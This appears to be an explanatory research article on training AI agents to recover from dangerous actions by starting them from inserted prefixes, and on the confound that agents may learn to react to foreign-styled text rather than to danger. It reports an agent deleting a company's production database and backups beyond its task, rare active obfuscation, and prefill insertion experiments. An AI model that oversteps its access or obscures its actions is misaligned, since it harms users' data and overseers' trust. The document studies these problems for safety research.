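# Off-policy prefixes that differ in style from the policy's own outputs as a training confound

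## Why are agents trained on continuations of text they did not write?

A language-model agent carries out a task in steps. It reads an instruction, then repeatedly writes some reasoning and a command and reads the command's output until the task ends. Such agents edit code and administer servers, and some of the mistakes they can make do permanent damage. Developers want an agent that has started on such a mistake to stop, undo what it can, and tell someone. Situations that call for this seldom arise in training, so developers often construct them by placing the first part of an episode in the agent's record, as if the agent had produced it, and training the agent on what it does next.

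The inserted text usually reads differently from the agent's own output. This creates a possible confound, a second feature that varies together with the one the trainer cares about. The agent may learn to change course when the text doesn't look like its own, but continue when its own writing leads to the same danger.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of training methods, put this in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the rule that gives probabilities to actions is the policy. "The policy" will always mean the model in training. The probability of a whole text *y* of *T* tokens after a prompt *x* is the product of the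 probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Belayer* (2026), a paper on making reinforcement learning robust to faults, divides the training loop into three stages. First, the policy generates a batch of rollouts, each an episode consisting of the model's text and the environment's responses. Second, the training system computes a reward for each rollout. Third, it updates the model's parameters, and the new policy generates the next batch. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan et al., 2026) trains agents that work in a command shell, with a basic reward of 1 if all tests pass on the final state of the machine and 0 otherwise.

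Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, follow the common practice of sampling several rollouts from one starting point and subtracting the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

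Text is on-policy if the current policy sampled it and off-policy otherwise. Human demonstrations and a teacher model's outputs are off-policy, and Zhao and colleagues also classify replayed episodes from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy. On-policy training is attractive because it corrects the policy in the states it visits, but it gives no practice in other states.

### Why ordinary sampling misses the dangerous moments

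Suppose a policy gets into a certain kind of dangerous situation in one episode out of 10,000. A batch of 1,000 rollouts then has about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of containing no such episode, and one appears about every ten batches on average. Even that episode provides little training signal, because the other rollouts in its group never reached the dangerous situation. Their rewards reflect how well the task went without it, so comparing the episode with them gives hardly any information about how to behave once in danger.

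Measurements on chat models show how much small samples can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These rates are for single replies to openly harmful questions and don't measure how agents behave, but they show that a behaviour can be almost absent from a test and still have a definite probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may look safe in a small trial but reveal dangerous information when deployed across billions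 of requests. For agents, Anthropic reported seeing "active obfuscation in rare cases" with previous versions in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview.

The problem is worse for agents because their episodes are long. A terminal agent takes dozens of steps per task, each of them partly random. Tian and colleagues point out that if every episode starts afresh, a trainer can correct a specific misbehaviour only if the identical misbehaviour happens again. They therefore record episodes, find the wrong steps, and start new groups of 16 rollouts from the recorded text and machine state just before a wrong step. This recorded part of the episode, already in place when the policy begins to generate, is called a prefix. All 16 rollouts face the same situation, so their rewards can differ because of how they handle it. Starting from such prefixes accounted for 7.9 points of the trained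 agent's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 command-line tasks. Eight kinds of error made up 52.1% of all wrong steps, but the same step seldom recurred in the same setting. The case for starting from a prefix is stronger when the danger is rare even as a type.

Setlur and colleagues met the same obstacle in mathematics. They call a problem hard if 512 attempts by the model yield almost no correct solutions. On such problems all the sampled solutions fail, so the advantages vanish and learning stalls. To fix this, they supply the opening of a correct solution and let the policy finish it. Safety training also starts the policy from a prefix, but when that prefix has begun something dangerous, the policy has to abandon it rather than follow it as it should in mathematics.

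### A prefix that has begun to delete a database

The running example is a coding agent that a user asks to free disk space on a server. In the prefix, the agent has listed the largest directories, mistaken the biggest one for leftover test data, and written a command to delete it. The directory holds the company's production database. The policy generates the text from this point, before the command has run.

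This is a forced prefix, or prefill, because the trainer, rather than the policy, supplied it. Recovery means stopping, undoing or reporting a dangerous course of action that the prefix has begun. Here, the agent recovers by not running the command and telling the user what it was about to do. A simple reward would be 1 for that and 0 for deleting the database. The prefix goes one step further than those of Tian and colleagues, which end before the error, so the agent has to back out of a mistake rather than avoid one.

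Such accidents do happen. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* report founder Jer Crane's account of how a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, his small company that makes software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It found an access key meant for something else and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the deletion required no confirmation.

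An agent's prefix includes the state of its machine as well as text. If the record shows a large directory that the machine does not have, the policy's next command will reveal the mismatch. *Belayer* therefore defines a consistent prefix as the logged text, the files and the state of the running system together. Tian and colleagues rebuilt the machine by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, and kept a prefix only if every command returned exactly the recorded output. Of 640 prefixes, 219 passed. The rest failed because outputs depended on the time, on chance or on the network.

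### Where the text comes from

A person can write the prefix by hand, or write a template that a program fills in. This gives close control over the danger, but the text departs from the policy's habits in phrasing and reasoning. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from school algebra. The human reference solution and the one by Llama 3 8B Instruct both find that the sum of the reciprocals of a quadratic's roots is −3/4. The human calls the roots *a* and *b* and simplifies a fraction, while the model calls them *r*₁ and *r*₂ and cites Vieta's formulas by name. The two solutions are the same in substance, but a reader who knew the model's style could still tell them apart.

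Another language model can produce prefixes in bulk. Its sentences may look machine-made like the policy's, but model families differ in how they lay out their reasoning, how they format tool calls, and how competent they are. A prefix from a much stronger model may show careful work followed by an uncharacteristic blunder, while one from a weaker model may contain errors that the policy no longer makes. Tian and colleagues limited the mismatch by choosing a teacher from the policy's own family (Qwen3.8-27B for a Qwen3.5-4B policy), so that the teacher's corrections would stay close to what the policy would write. Their prefixes contain the policy's own steps, interrupted by the teacher's wherever the policy had gone wrong. Setlur and colleagues, by contrast, also tried prefixes from a Qwen model on a policy derived from Llama.

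Text from older checkpoints, the saved earlier versions of the policy, is much closer to the policy's current style. *Self-ReSET* (2026), a method for training models to recover from unsafe reasoning, stores unsafe passages that the policy produced earlier in the run and starts recovery rollouts from them. These passages match the policy's current style except where later updates have changed it. A checkpoint from before safety training is also useful because it may still make the dangerous choice fairly often, but its style may differ more because more updates separate it from the current policy.

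A trainer can also get dangerous prefixes from the current policy by telling it to act recklessly, saving the result and removing the instruction. This makes the prefix own-written, as opposed to a foreign prefix written by a person, another model or a program. An own-written prefix can still sound odd, because the policy wrote it in a different context and may refer to the removed instruction. The procedure in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) avoids the missing instruction. It splits a destructive goal, such as erasing a system directory, into requests that each look harmless. The base agent carries them out over several turns, and the prefix ends just before the agent's final response. The requests stay in the record, so the cause of the agent's behaviour is visible.

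Saving and reloading a transcript can also introduce differences from the policy's own outputs. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Inspect, a widely used program for testing models. When Inspect reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it inserted hidden tags that marked internal content. The tags were visible only in the raw requests to the model, so a trainer reading the transcript on a screen would have missed them. Wang and colleagues also report that a model's own transcripts can differ from foreign ones in the conventions of the surrounding software, the length of the episode and whether the task succeeded. The instructions to models in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a study of how models respond to their own generations, list stylistic signs of foreign text: an opening phrase the model would not naturally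 choose, an abrupt change of style, and a voice that seems like someone else's. Any feature of a prefix that shows the policy did not write it is an authorship cue.

### Surprise at the decision and surprise at the wording

Many of these cues affect the text's log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the text. Taking the logarithm turns the product above into a sum over tokens. The negative log-likelihood measures surprise, in nats if the logarithm is natural. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses the standard per-token version, the average surprise in nats per token, whose exponential is the perplexity. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1.

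A dangerous prefix can surprise the policy in two ways. The policy may seldom do such a thing, and it may seldom put things like that. Let *d* stand for the decision that the text embodies, here the decision to delete the production database. The probability of *d* is the total probability of all the texts that embody it. Since a given text settles which decision it embodies, the surprise splits exactly:

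$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\log P(d \mid x)}_{\text{decision}} \;+\; \underbrace{-\log P(y \mid x, d)}_{\text{wording}}$$

The two parts can share tokens. Much of the decision is in the path given to the delete command, but part of it is already in an earlier sentence that identifies the directory as old test data.

Suppose the policy makes this decision once in 10,000 episodes, which gives it a surprisal of 9.2 nats, the natural logarithm of 10,000. Suppose also that the prefix is 60 tokens long, with a surprisal of 0.3 nats per token in the policy's own wording and 1.5 nats per token in wording from another source.

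| Wording of the prefix | Decision | Wording | Total | Decision's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 9.2 nats | 18 nats | 27.2 nats | 34% |
| Foreign | 9.2 nats | 90 nats | 99.2 nats | 9% |

Both rows describe the same danger. An unremarkable text by the policy averages 0.30 nats per token, the dangerous one in the policy's own words averages 0.45, and the dangerous one in words that are not its own averages 1.65. The first two values are close enough that ordinary variation between texts can hide the difference. The third is much higher, and nearly all of its difference from the unremarkable text comes from the wording.

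The assumed rates are of a realistic order of magnitude. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers and on reference answers to the same questions. It averaged 1.34 on the model's own answers and 2.45 on the reference answers for mathematics problems, and 1.16 and 4.83 for short programming tasks. These figures correspond to roughly 0.29 and 0.90 nats per token for mathematics, and 0.15 and 1.57 for programming. The conversion is approximate because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. The model's own answers were also sampled at a setting that favours probable tokens and then filtered for correctness, and both steps probably make them more predictable than its usual output.

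A trainer can make the wording more likely under the policy, most directly by having the policy write it. Wu and colleagues had models rephrase the reference answers in their own style, which lowered Llama's perplexity from 4.83 to 1.69 on the programming tasks but only from 2.45 to 2.11 in mathematics. Rewording does not make the decision itself more likely. If a trainer sampled the policy 10,000 times and kept, word for word, the one episode with the fatal command, the decision would still contribute 9.2 nats. Setlur and colleagues reach the same quantity in their analysis of prefixes that come from sampling the base model until it succeeds. If this takes at most *R* attempts, the divergence between the source of the prefixes and the base model grows only with the logarithm of *R*. The decision adds much less than the 72 nats from foreign wording in the example, but its contribution remains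 as long as the policy rarely makes that decision. The contribution is larger for safer policies, reaching 13.8 nats for a policy that makes the decision in one episode in a million.

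## How can a policy learn to react to foreign text instead of danger?

The confound arises because trainers mostly insert a prefix to create a danger, so foreign wording and danger tend to appear together in recovery training.

### Four kinds of prefix

A prefix can be dangerous or safe, and either kind can be foreign or written by the policy itself. In the running example, the dangerous prefix ends with a command to delete the production database. A safe counterpart ends with a similar command to delete a directory that actually holds old test data. The agent should stop after the dangerous prefix and continue after the safe one, no matter who wrote them.

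A trainer who mixes forced dangerous prefixes with ordinary tasks fills only two of the four cells that combine danger and authorship. The dangerous prefixes are all foreign text, while the policy writes the ordinary episodes itself, and those are almost always safe. A policy can fit this training by stopping when the situation is dangerous (the danger rule), when the text is foreign (the authorship rule), or only when both are true (the two-cue rule). The last three columns give the share of episodes in which each policy stops, assuming it stops in 95% of episodes when its rule applies and in 10% when it doesn't.

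| Prefix | In training? | Right action | Danger rule | Authorship rule | Two-cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, foreign | Yes | Stop | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Safe, own-written | Yes | Continue | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Safe, foreign | Only if added | Continue | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Dangerous, own-written | Almost never | Stop | 95% | 10% | 10% |

The three policies behave identically on the training prefixes, so they earn the same rewards and training does not select between them. They behave differently in deployment, where the text leading into danger is the agent's own. If the agent gets into danger this way once in 10,000 episodes, a policy with the danger rule fails to recover in 5 episodes per million, and one with the authorship rule fails in 90.

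An obvious fix is to add safe foreign prefixes and penalise needless stopping. Suppose the reward is 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, and half the foreign prefixes are safe. The danger rule then gets an average reward of 0.925 on foreign prefixes and the authorship rule only 0.50, so training pushes the policy away from the authorship rule. But the two-cue rule also gets 0.925. It still stops in 95% of the dangerous training episodes, but in only 10% of dangerous episodes where the policy wrote the text itself.

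A policy can stop or continue in each of four cases: foreign danger, foreign safe text, own-written danger, and own-written safe text. That allows 16 possible rules, and each case the trainer covers rules out half of those that remain. Training on foreign danger and ordinary safe episodes leaves four rules: stop on danger, stop on foreign text, stop only when both are present, or stop when either is present. Adding safe foreign prefixes rules out the second and fourth, which stop on all foreign text. The two remaining rules differ only on own-written danger.

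In practice the last cell contains a few examples, because ordinary training episodes include an occasional accident. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when such exceptions are too few to matter. They consider a proxy goal that mostly calls for the same behaviour as the true goal. They call a training situation "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and "distinguishing" otherwise. Training only finds a policy whose average reward is within some tolerance of the best. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, they prove that if the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than this tolerance, a policy that pursues the proxy can still fall within it.

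If danger appeared in the policy's own writing in one of every 10,000 ordinary episodes, it would lower the two-cue rule's average reward in ordinary episodes by 0.85 × 0.0001, or 0.000085. No realistic training run is that accurate. The theorem shows that the wrong policy can survive training, but not how likely training is to find it.

### Precedents in classification and imitation

Researchers who study image classifiers call this kind of failure shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In one of its examples, a network used the source of an image as a stand-in for its content, much as the authorship rule does. The network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans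 from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network classified new images of this sort correctly but failed when the shapes switched places, because it had learned location rather than shape. Test scores can't distinguish the two rules if the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Likewise, a trainer who tests recovery on held-out foreign dangerous prefixes will measure 95% for all three policies in the table.

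The sequential version of the problem comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes. A network with the dashboard masked out drives well. The paper also reprints results from an earlier driving simulation, in which a policy that saw the car's past path predicted held-out expert actions better than one that did not, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020)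 addresses the common case in which the misleading cue is the agent's previous action, visible in its own history. The authorship cue is also in the history, but whereas braking causes the brake light to come on, the trainer's decision to insert a prefix causes both the foreign wording and the danger.

The analogy with reinforcement learning is weak in one respect, because an imitator never finds out what its own actions lead to. De Haan and colleagues corrected the confusion by letting candidate policies act and scoring them by the reward they collected, which took only tens of episodes on two simple control tasks. Reinforcement learning does this from the start, so a driver that waited for the brake light would hit something, lose reward and change. But a policy that starts from a forced prefix can only try out different continuations. It can't turn the foreign prefix into one of its own,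 so it never experiences the case that would correct the rule. The exception is a danger that builds up slowly. If the policy carries on for several steps before it stops, it is by then reacting partly to its own text. This doesn't help in the database example, where the next step is already too late.

Experiments confirm that learning from reward doesn't prevent shortcuts when training never separates the cues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

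In these games the designer can place the coin anywhere, but a trainer who wants a dangerous prefix written by the policy itself can't simply write one, because the prefix would then be foreign text.

### What makes the shortcut likely

A policy can learn to react to foreign wording if it can detect the wording and the wording reliably predicts danger. In the earlier example, foreign wording added 72 nats of surprise, which gives the policy a large signal to detect. The wording reliably predicts danger when every forced prefix is dangerous. Whether the policy then learns to react to the wording instead of the danger depends on how easily it can detect each.

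In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two features and varied both properties. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. Networks could even rely more on a feature that was right 85% of the time than on one that was right 90% of the time, if the first was sufficiently more available. This bias grew with network depth, and linear models had little of it. In images, features that covered more pixels were more available.

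*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme result. Its training data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each fully predictive, but the networks relied only on the simple one. Scrambling that feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling the complex ones left it perfect.

Foreign wording is probably a more available feature than danger. It affects tokens throughout the prefix, much as a large object covers many pixels. To recognise the danger, the policy has to connect a path in the command with evidence, perhaps many steps earlier, that the directory holds live data. This is an argument by analogy, since the experiments used small networks and image classifiers. A large language model may easily recognise some dangers, such as a command to erase a whole disk.

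More training of the same kind won't necessarily help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the data once the rule is known. A learner gives up a simple shortcut for a complex feature only when the feature shortens the data by more than it lengthens the rule. If authorship predicts the right action as well as danger does, the danger rule shortens the data no more than the authorship rule does, however many episodes the trainer adds. The danger rule gains an advantage in episodes where the policy wrote the dangerous text itself. There the authorship rule gives "stop" a probability of 10% and the danger rule gives it 95%, so the danger rule saves ln(0.95/0.10), or about 2.25 nats, per episode. If it took 1,000 more nats to describe than the authorship rule, about 445 such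 episodes would make up the difference. The 1,000 is invented, and policies trained on reward need not behave like compressors, but the calculation indicates that the episodes that matter are those with danger in the policy's own writing.

Once the trainer has added safe foreign prefixes, a preference for simple rules should now favour the danger rule over the two-cue rule, which requires the policy to recognise both danger and authorship. But the policy may still learn the two-cue rule, because training changes the rule it already has. If it first learned to stop on foreign text, it may keep that habit and add an exception for safe cases. Ordinary training episodes also encourage the two-cue rule, because they keep rewarding the policy for continuing from its own text.

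Language models can learn to make a behaviour depend on an irrelevant cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) studied models trained to write insecure code, which also makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After training on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even with 90% insecure code in the mix. The rate was 25.0% when the instructions also asked for the answer as a Python string. The harmless data had confined the behaviour to contexts that looked like the code data. In recovery training, the worry is that episodes the policy wrote itself will confine a wanted behaviour to foreign text. The experiment used supervised training, so it is a precedent for the two-cue rule rather than direct evidence of it.

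In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found similar cue-dependence in released models. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Some feature of the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user. The researchers used an automated tool to find such failures, then reworded the prompts. The failures generally still occurred in tens of percent of samples, so they did not depend on one exact wording. In Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, the researchers traced failures to accidental patterns in the supervised data that had persisted through later reinforcement learning.

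### What works against it

A policy that has had safety training already stops at some dangers in its own episodes. Recovery training can strengthen that response instead of teaching a new one that depends on who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues warn that such responses can be mistaken for recognition of inserted text. A model that refuses to continue a passage about taking over the world may be reacting to the content, and its refusal doesn't show that it noticed the tampering. The existing response should help most with flagrant dangers and least with ones like the mistaken directory, which the policy gets into because it doesn't recognise them.

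Shared representations are another reason for optimism. The policy processes foreign text and its own text with the same parameters, so what it learns from one can carry over to the other. In the mathematics experiments by Setlur and colleagues, more than half of the prefixes for one problem mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the policy at first used it in close to 90% of its continuations. The theorem turned out to be a poor approach, and training made the policy drop it even though the prefixes still mentioned it. When the policy learned or dropped a strategy in this way, its unprefixed solutions soon changed too. This is encouraging because the policy learned to abandon something that the inserted text had begun. However, the goal in those experiments was to solve the problem whether or not there was a prefix, so authorship did not indicate the right action. It does when the right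 action is to stop after foreign text and carry on after the policy's own.

Mixed data can also separate the cues if it includes cases where they disagree. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that pretrained models resist misleading cues by generalising from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were very scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The amount needed varies, though. In a maze where the reward was at first always in one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using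 location as a cue until the reward ranged over quite a large region.

General safety data does not replace these counterexamples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), four models trained on research tasks began to misbehave in a privacy-sensitive setting. Adding between 500 and 4,000 examples of safe answers did not reliably reduce the misbehaviour, even when the safe examples outnumbered the original training data four to one. For recovery training, the useful counterexamples to the two-cue rule are examples of danger in text the policy wrote itself, and a modest number might be enough.

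### Two other faults with similar symptoms

An agent can also do badly in use because the training prefixes covered the wrong dangers, or because it learned to recover from danger without learning to stay out of it. Let *s* be a dangerous situation, *p*(*s*) the chance that the policy gets into it in an ordinary episode, and *r*<sub>own</sub>(*s*) the chance that it recovers after getting there in its own words. If an episode contains at most one such situation, the rate of accidents is:

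$$H = \sum_s p(s)\,\bigl[1 - r_{\text{own}}(s)\bigr]$$

Training on foreign prefixes directly raises *r*<sub>foreign</sub>(*s*) rather than *r*<sub>own</sub>(*s*), and only for the situations the trainer included. The authorship confound is the gap between *r*<sub>foreign</sub> and *r*<sub>own</sub> in the same situation.

If the prefixes describe states that the policy never reaches, its recovery may not depend on whose words they use. Suppose an older model often mistook live databases for test data, and the current policy never does but sometimes overwrites backups. Training on the older model's mistake may teach the policy to recover from it perfectly, in anyone's words, and still prevent no accidents, because the policy's probability of reaching that state, *p*(*s*), is zero. A tester can detect this by keeping the authorship fixed and comparing recovery in the situations used for training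 with recovery in situations that the policy got into by itself.

A policy may also learn to back out of the deletion 95% of the time but start it as often as before, so *p*(*s*) does not fall. Counting how often danger arises in ordinary episodes before and after training would reveal this. Results from Setlur and colleagues give some reason to expect improvement at the beginning of an episode as well. Training only on prefixed problems eventually raised their policy's success on the same problems without a prefix, though this took longer when all the training prefixes were very long. But a policy that practises abandoning bad openings gets less direct guidance on what a good opening looks like than one that practises completing correct ones.

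### A test that separates the rules

The four-cell table also provides a way to test which rule a policy has learned. A tester gives the trained policy pairs of dangerous prefixes that describe the same situation and differ only in authorship, then compares the recovery rates. Pairs of safe prefixes serve as controls. A policy with the danger rule responds the same way to both prefixes in a pair, whether they are dangerous or safe. A policy with the authorship rule stops far more often on foreign text in both cases, and one with the two-cue rule does so only when the text is dangerous. A dangerous prefix written by the policy itself is an example of what Geirhos and colleagues call a cue conflict, like a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture.

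The two versions of each episode must differ only in style. The tester can take dangerous episodes that the policy wrote itself and have another model reword the reasoning, keeping the commands, outputs and machine state the same. The rewording must not make the danger plainer. If the policy wrote "old data" and the other model writes "the old database", a higher recovery rate on the foreign version could be due to the hint. People who don't know which version is which can check for such hints. The tester should also compare recovery rates on the two versions before recovery training, because the model may already treat foreign text differently. Only a change in the gap between those rates is an effect of the training.

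*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar comparison, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained with supervised learning on pairs of its own wrong and corrected answers to mathematics problems. The paper measures how well the model corrected two sets of first attempts: a fixed set from before training, and new ones it produced as it trained. The model got better at correcting the fixed attempts, on new problems as well as training problems, but substantially worse at correcting its current ones.

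An authorship shortcut would produce that pattern, but the attempts were not matched. A model that has changed makes different mistakes, which may be harder to correct. The fixed attempts also came from an earlier state of the same model, so their style can't have been very foreign.

### How many episodes the test needs

Suppose the policy recovers from 95% of foreign dangers and 80% of own-written ones. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, with a two-sided test. The usual formula for two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ with mean *p̄* gives the number of independent episodes per cell:

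$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{1.69}{0.0225} \approx 75$$

Rounding 75.1 up gives 76 episodes per cell, or 304 for all four. Correcting for the fact that episodes come in whole numbers raises the requirement to 88 per cell. The gap between 95% and 10% in the table is so large that an exact test with five episodes per cell would have about an 83% chance of detecting it. Detecting a gap between 95% and 90% would take 435 episodes per cell.

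Distinguishing the two-cue rule from the authorship rule requires showing that authorship matters more for dangerous prefixes than for safe ones. This takes more data because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. If authorship changes the stopping rate by 15 points on dangerous prefixes and by zero on safe ones, where the policy stops 10% of the time, the test needs about 136 episodes per cell.

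These figures assume that every episode starts from a different prefix. Sixteen rollouts from one prefix provide less information than sixteen rollouts from different prefixes because their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, the tester needs 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 times as many episodes, or 304 per cell instead of 76. Using a new prefix for each episode avoids this increase, but the policy rarely writes dangerous prefixes itself. At one accident in 10,000 episodes, a tester who waited for 76 accidents would have to run about 760,000 episodes.

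## Can language models tell inserted text from their own?

A policy can learn to stop at foreign text only if it processes that text differently from its own. The gap in log-likelihood makes this plausible, but a model can assign a sentence low probability without behaving differently as a result. More direct evidence comes from experiments that insert text into a model's turn, then ask the model who wrote it or check whether the model accepts it.

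Wang and colleagues ran the largest set of such experiments. They use the term prefill awareness for a model's ability to distinguish inserted or edited text in its own turns from text it generated, and they score it in two ways. Detection means saying, when asked, that someone inserted text. Resistance means moving away from where the inserted text leads, whether or not the model says the text was inserted. For example, an agent resists the prefix if it backs out of an inserted command to delete the database.

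### Preferences with nothing at stake

A model may abandon dangerous text simply because it is dangerous, so the main experiment used harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept the question only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences. Eight models had enough to be included: three Claude models, two Gemini models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

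The researchers knew which option a model would normally choose, so they could insert text that argued for the other one. They inserted one of three things: the start of the model's reasoning, broken off mid-sentence; roughly the first 25 words of its answer; or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. Outsiders can't write into the hidden reasoning of some closed models, so for these the researchers put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, after a marker that opens a block of thinking. Once the model had answered, they asked it whether all of its text was its own. It could reply only "me" or "not me", without reasoning first. GPT-5 judged whether the model's final choice differed from the one in the inserted text.

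Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, and it never disowned text that really was its own.

| What the researchers inserted | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The last two columns, which cover trials where the model detected the insertion without resisting it or resisted without detecting it, add up to between 32% and 40% of trials. Opus 4.5 usually continued an answer even when it noticed that someone else had started it, and it usually accepted an earlier answer as its own even when it went on to reverse that answer. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all eight models (r = 0.08), so a model's answers about authorship don't reliably predict what it will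 do after an insertion.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the inserted answer openings, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing.

In these trials, the researchers asked the tested model to write an opening that leaned towards a given option, then inserted that opening into a context that left out the request. Some Claude models disowned many of these prefixes even though they had written them.

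To find out which cues Opus 4.5 relied on, the researchers collected 2,322 of its explanations of why it thought its text had been altered, and had another Claude model classify them. For inserted reasoning, 97% of the explanations mentioned an odd structure, above all the visible thinking marker, which Opus 4.5 seldom produces in casual conversation. For answer openings, 77% mentioned a voice that didn't sound like its own, and 57% mentioned claims it would not make, such as having tasted something. For complete earlier answers, 69% mentioned voice and 50% mentioned a contradiction between the earlier answer and the final one. Some of these contradictions exist only because the model had resisted the earlier answer, so resistance can lead to detection as well as result from it. The model also gave its explanations after the fact, so they may not describe what led to its judgment.

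How well a model detects inserted text depends heavily on how it is asked. In a comparison of wordings, letting Opus 4.5 reason before it replied raised its balanced accuracy from 72% to 96% on inserted reasoning that opposed its own. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted text that a model flags and the share of its own text that it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. On complete earlier answers, the figure rose from near chance to around 70%. A question that did not mention prefill attacks gave lower scores than the standard one in every condition. A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also made the model change its position more often when the complete earlier answer was its own, in 12% of cases instead of 1%. The instructions in *From Simulation to Enaction* go further and tell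 the model that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its response.

Agents in recovery training are not asked who wrote their prefixes. But many of them reason before they act, which gives them a chance to examine the text, and the same chance raised Opus 4.5's score.

### The same argument in another voice

Inserted text can stand out because of what it argues or how it is written. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues had other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2) each rewrite the insertions in its own style, keeping the position and arguments but without seeing the original question. A check then removed rewrites that no longer supported the intended position. This left versions of each insertion in the tested model's own style and in other models' styles. In each style, some insertions supported the option the tested model preferred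 and others opposed it.

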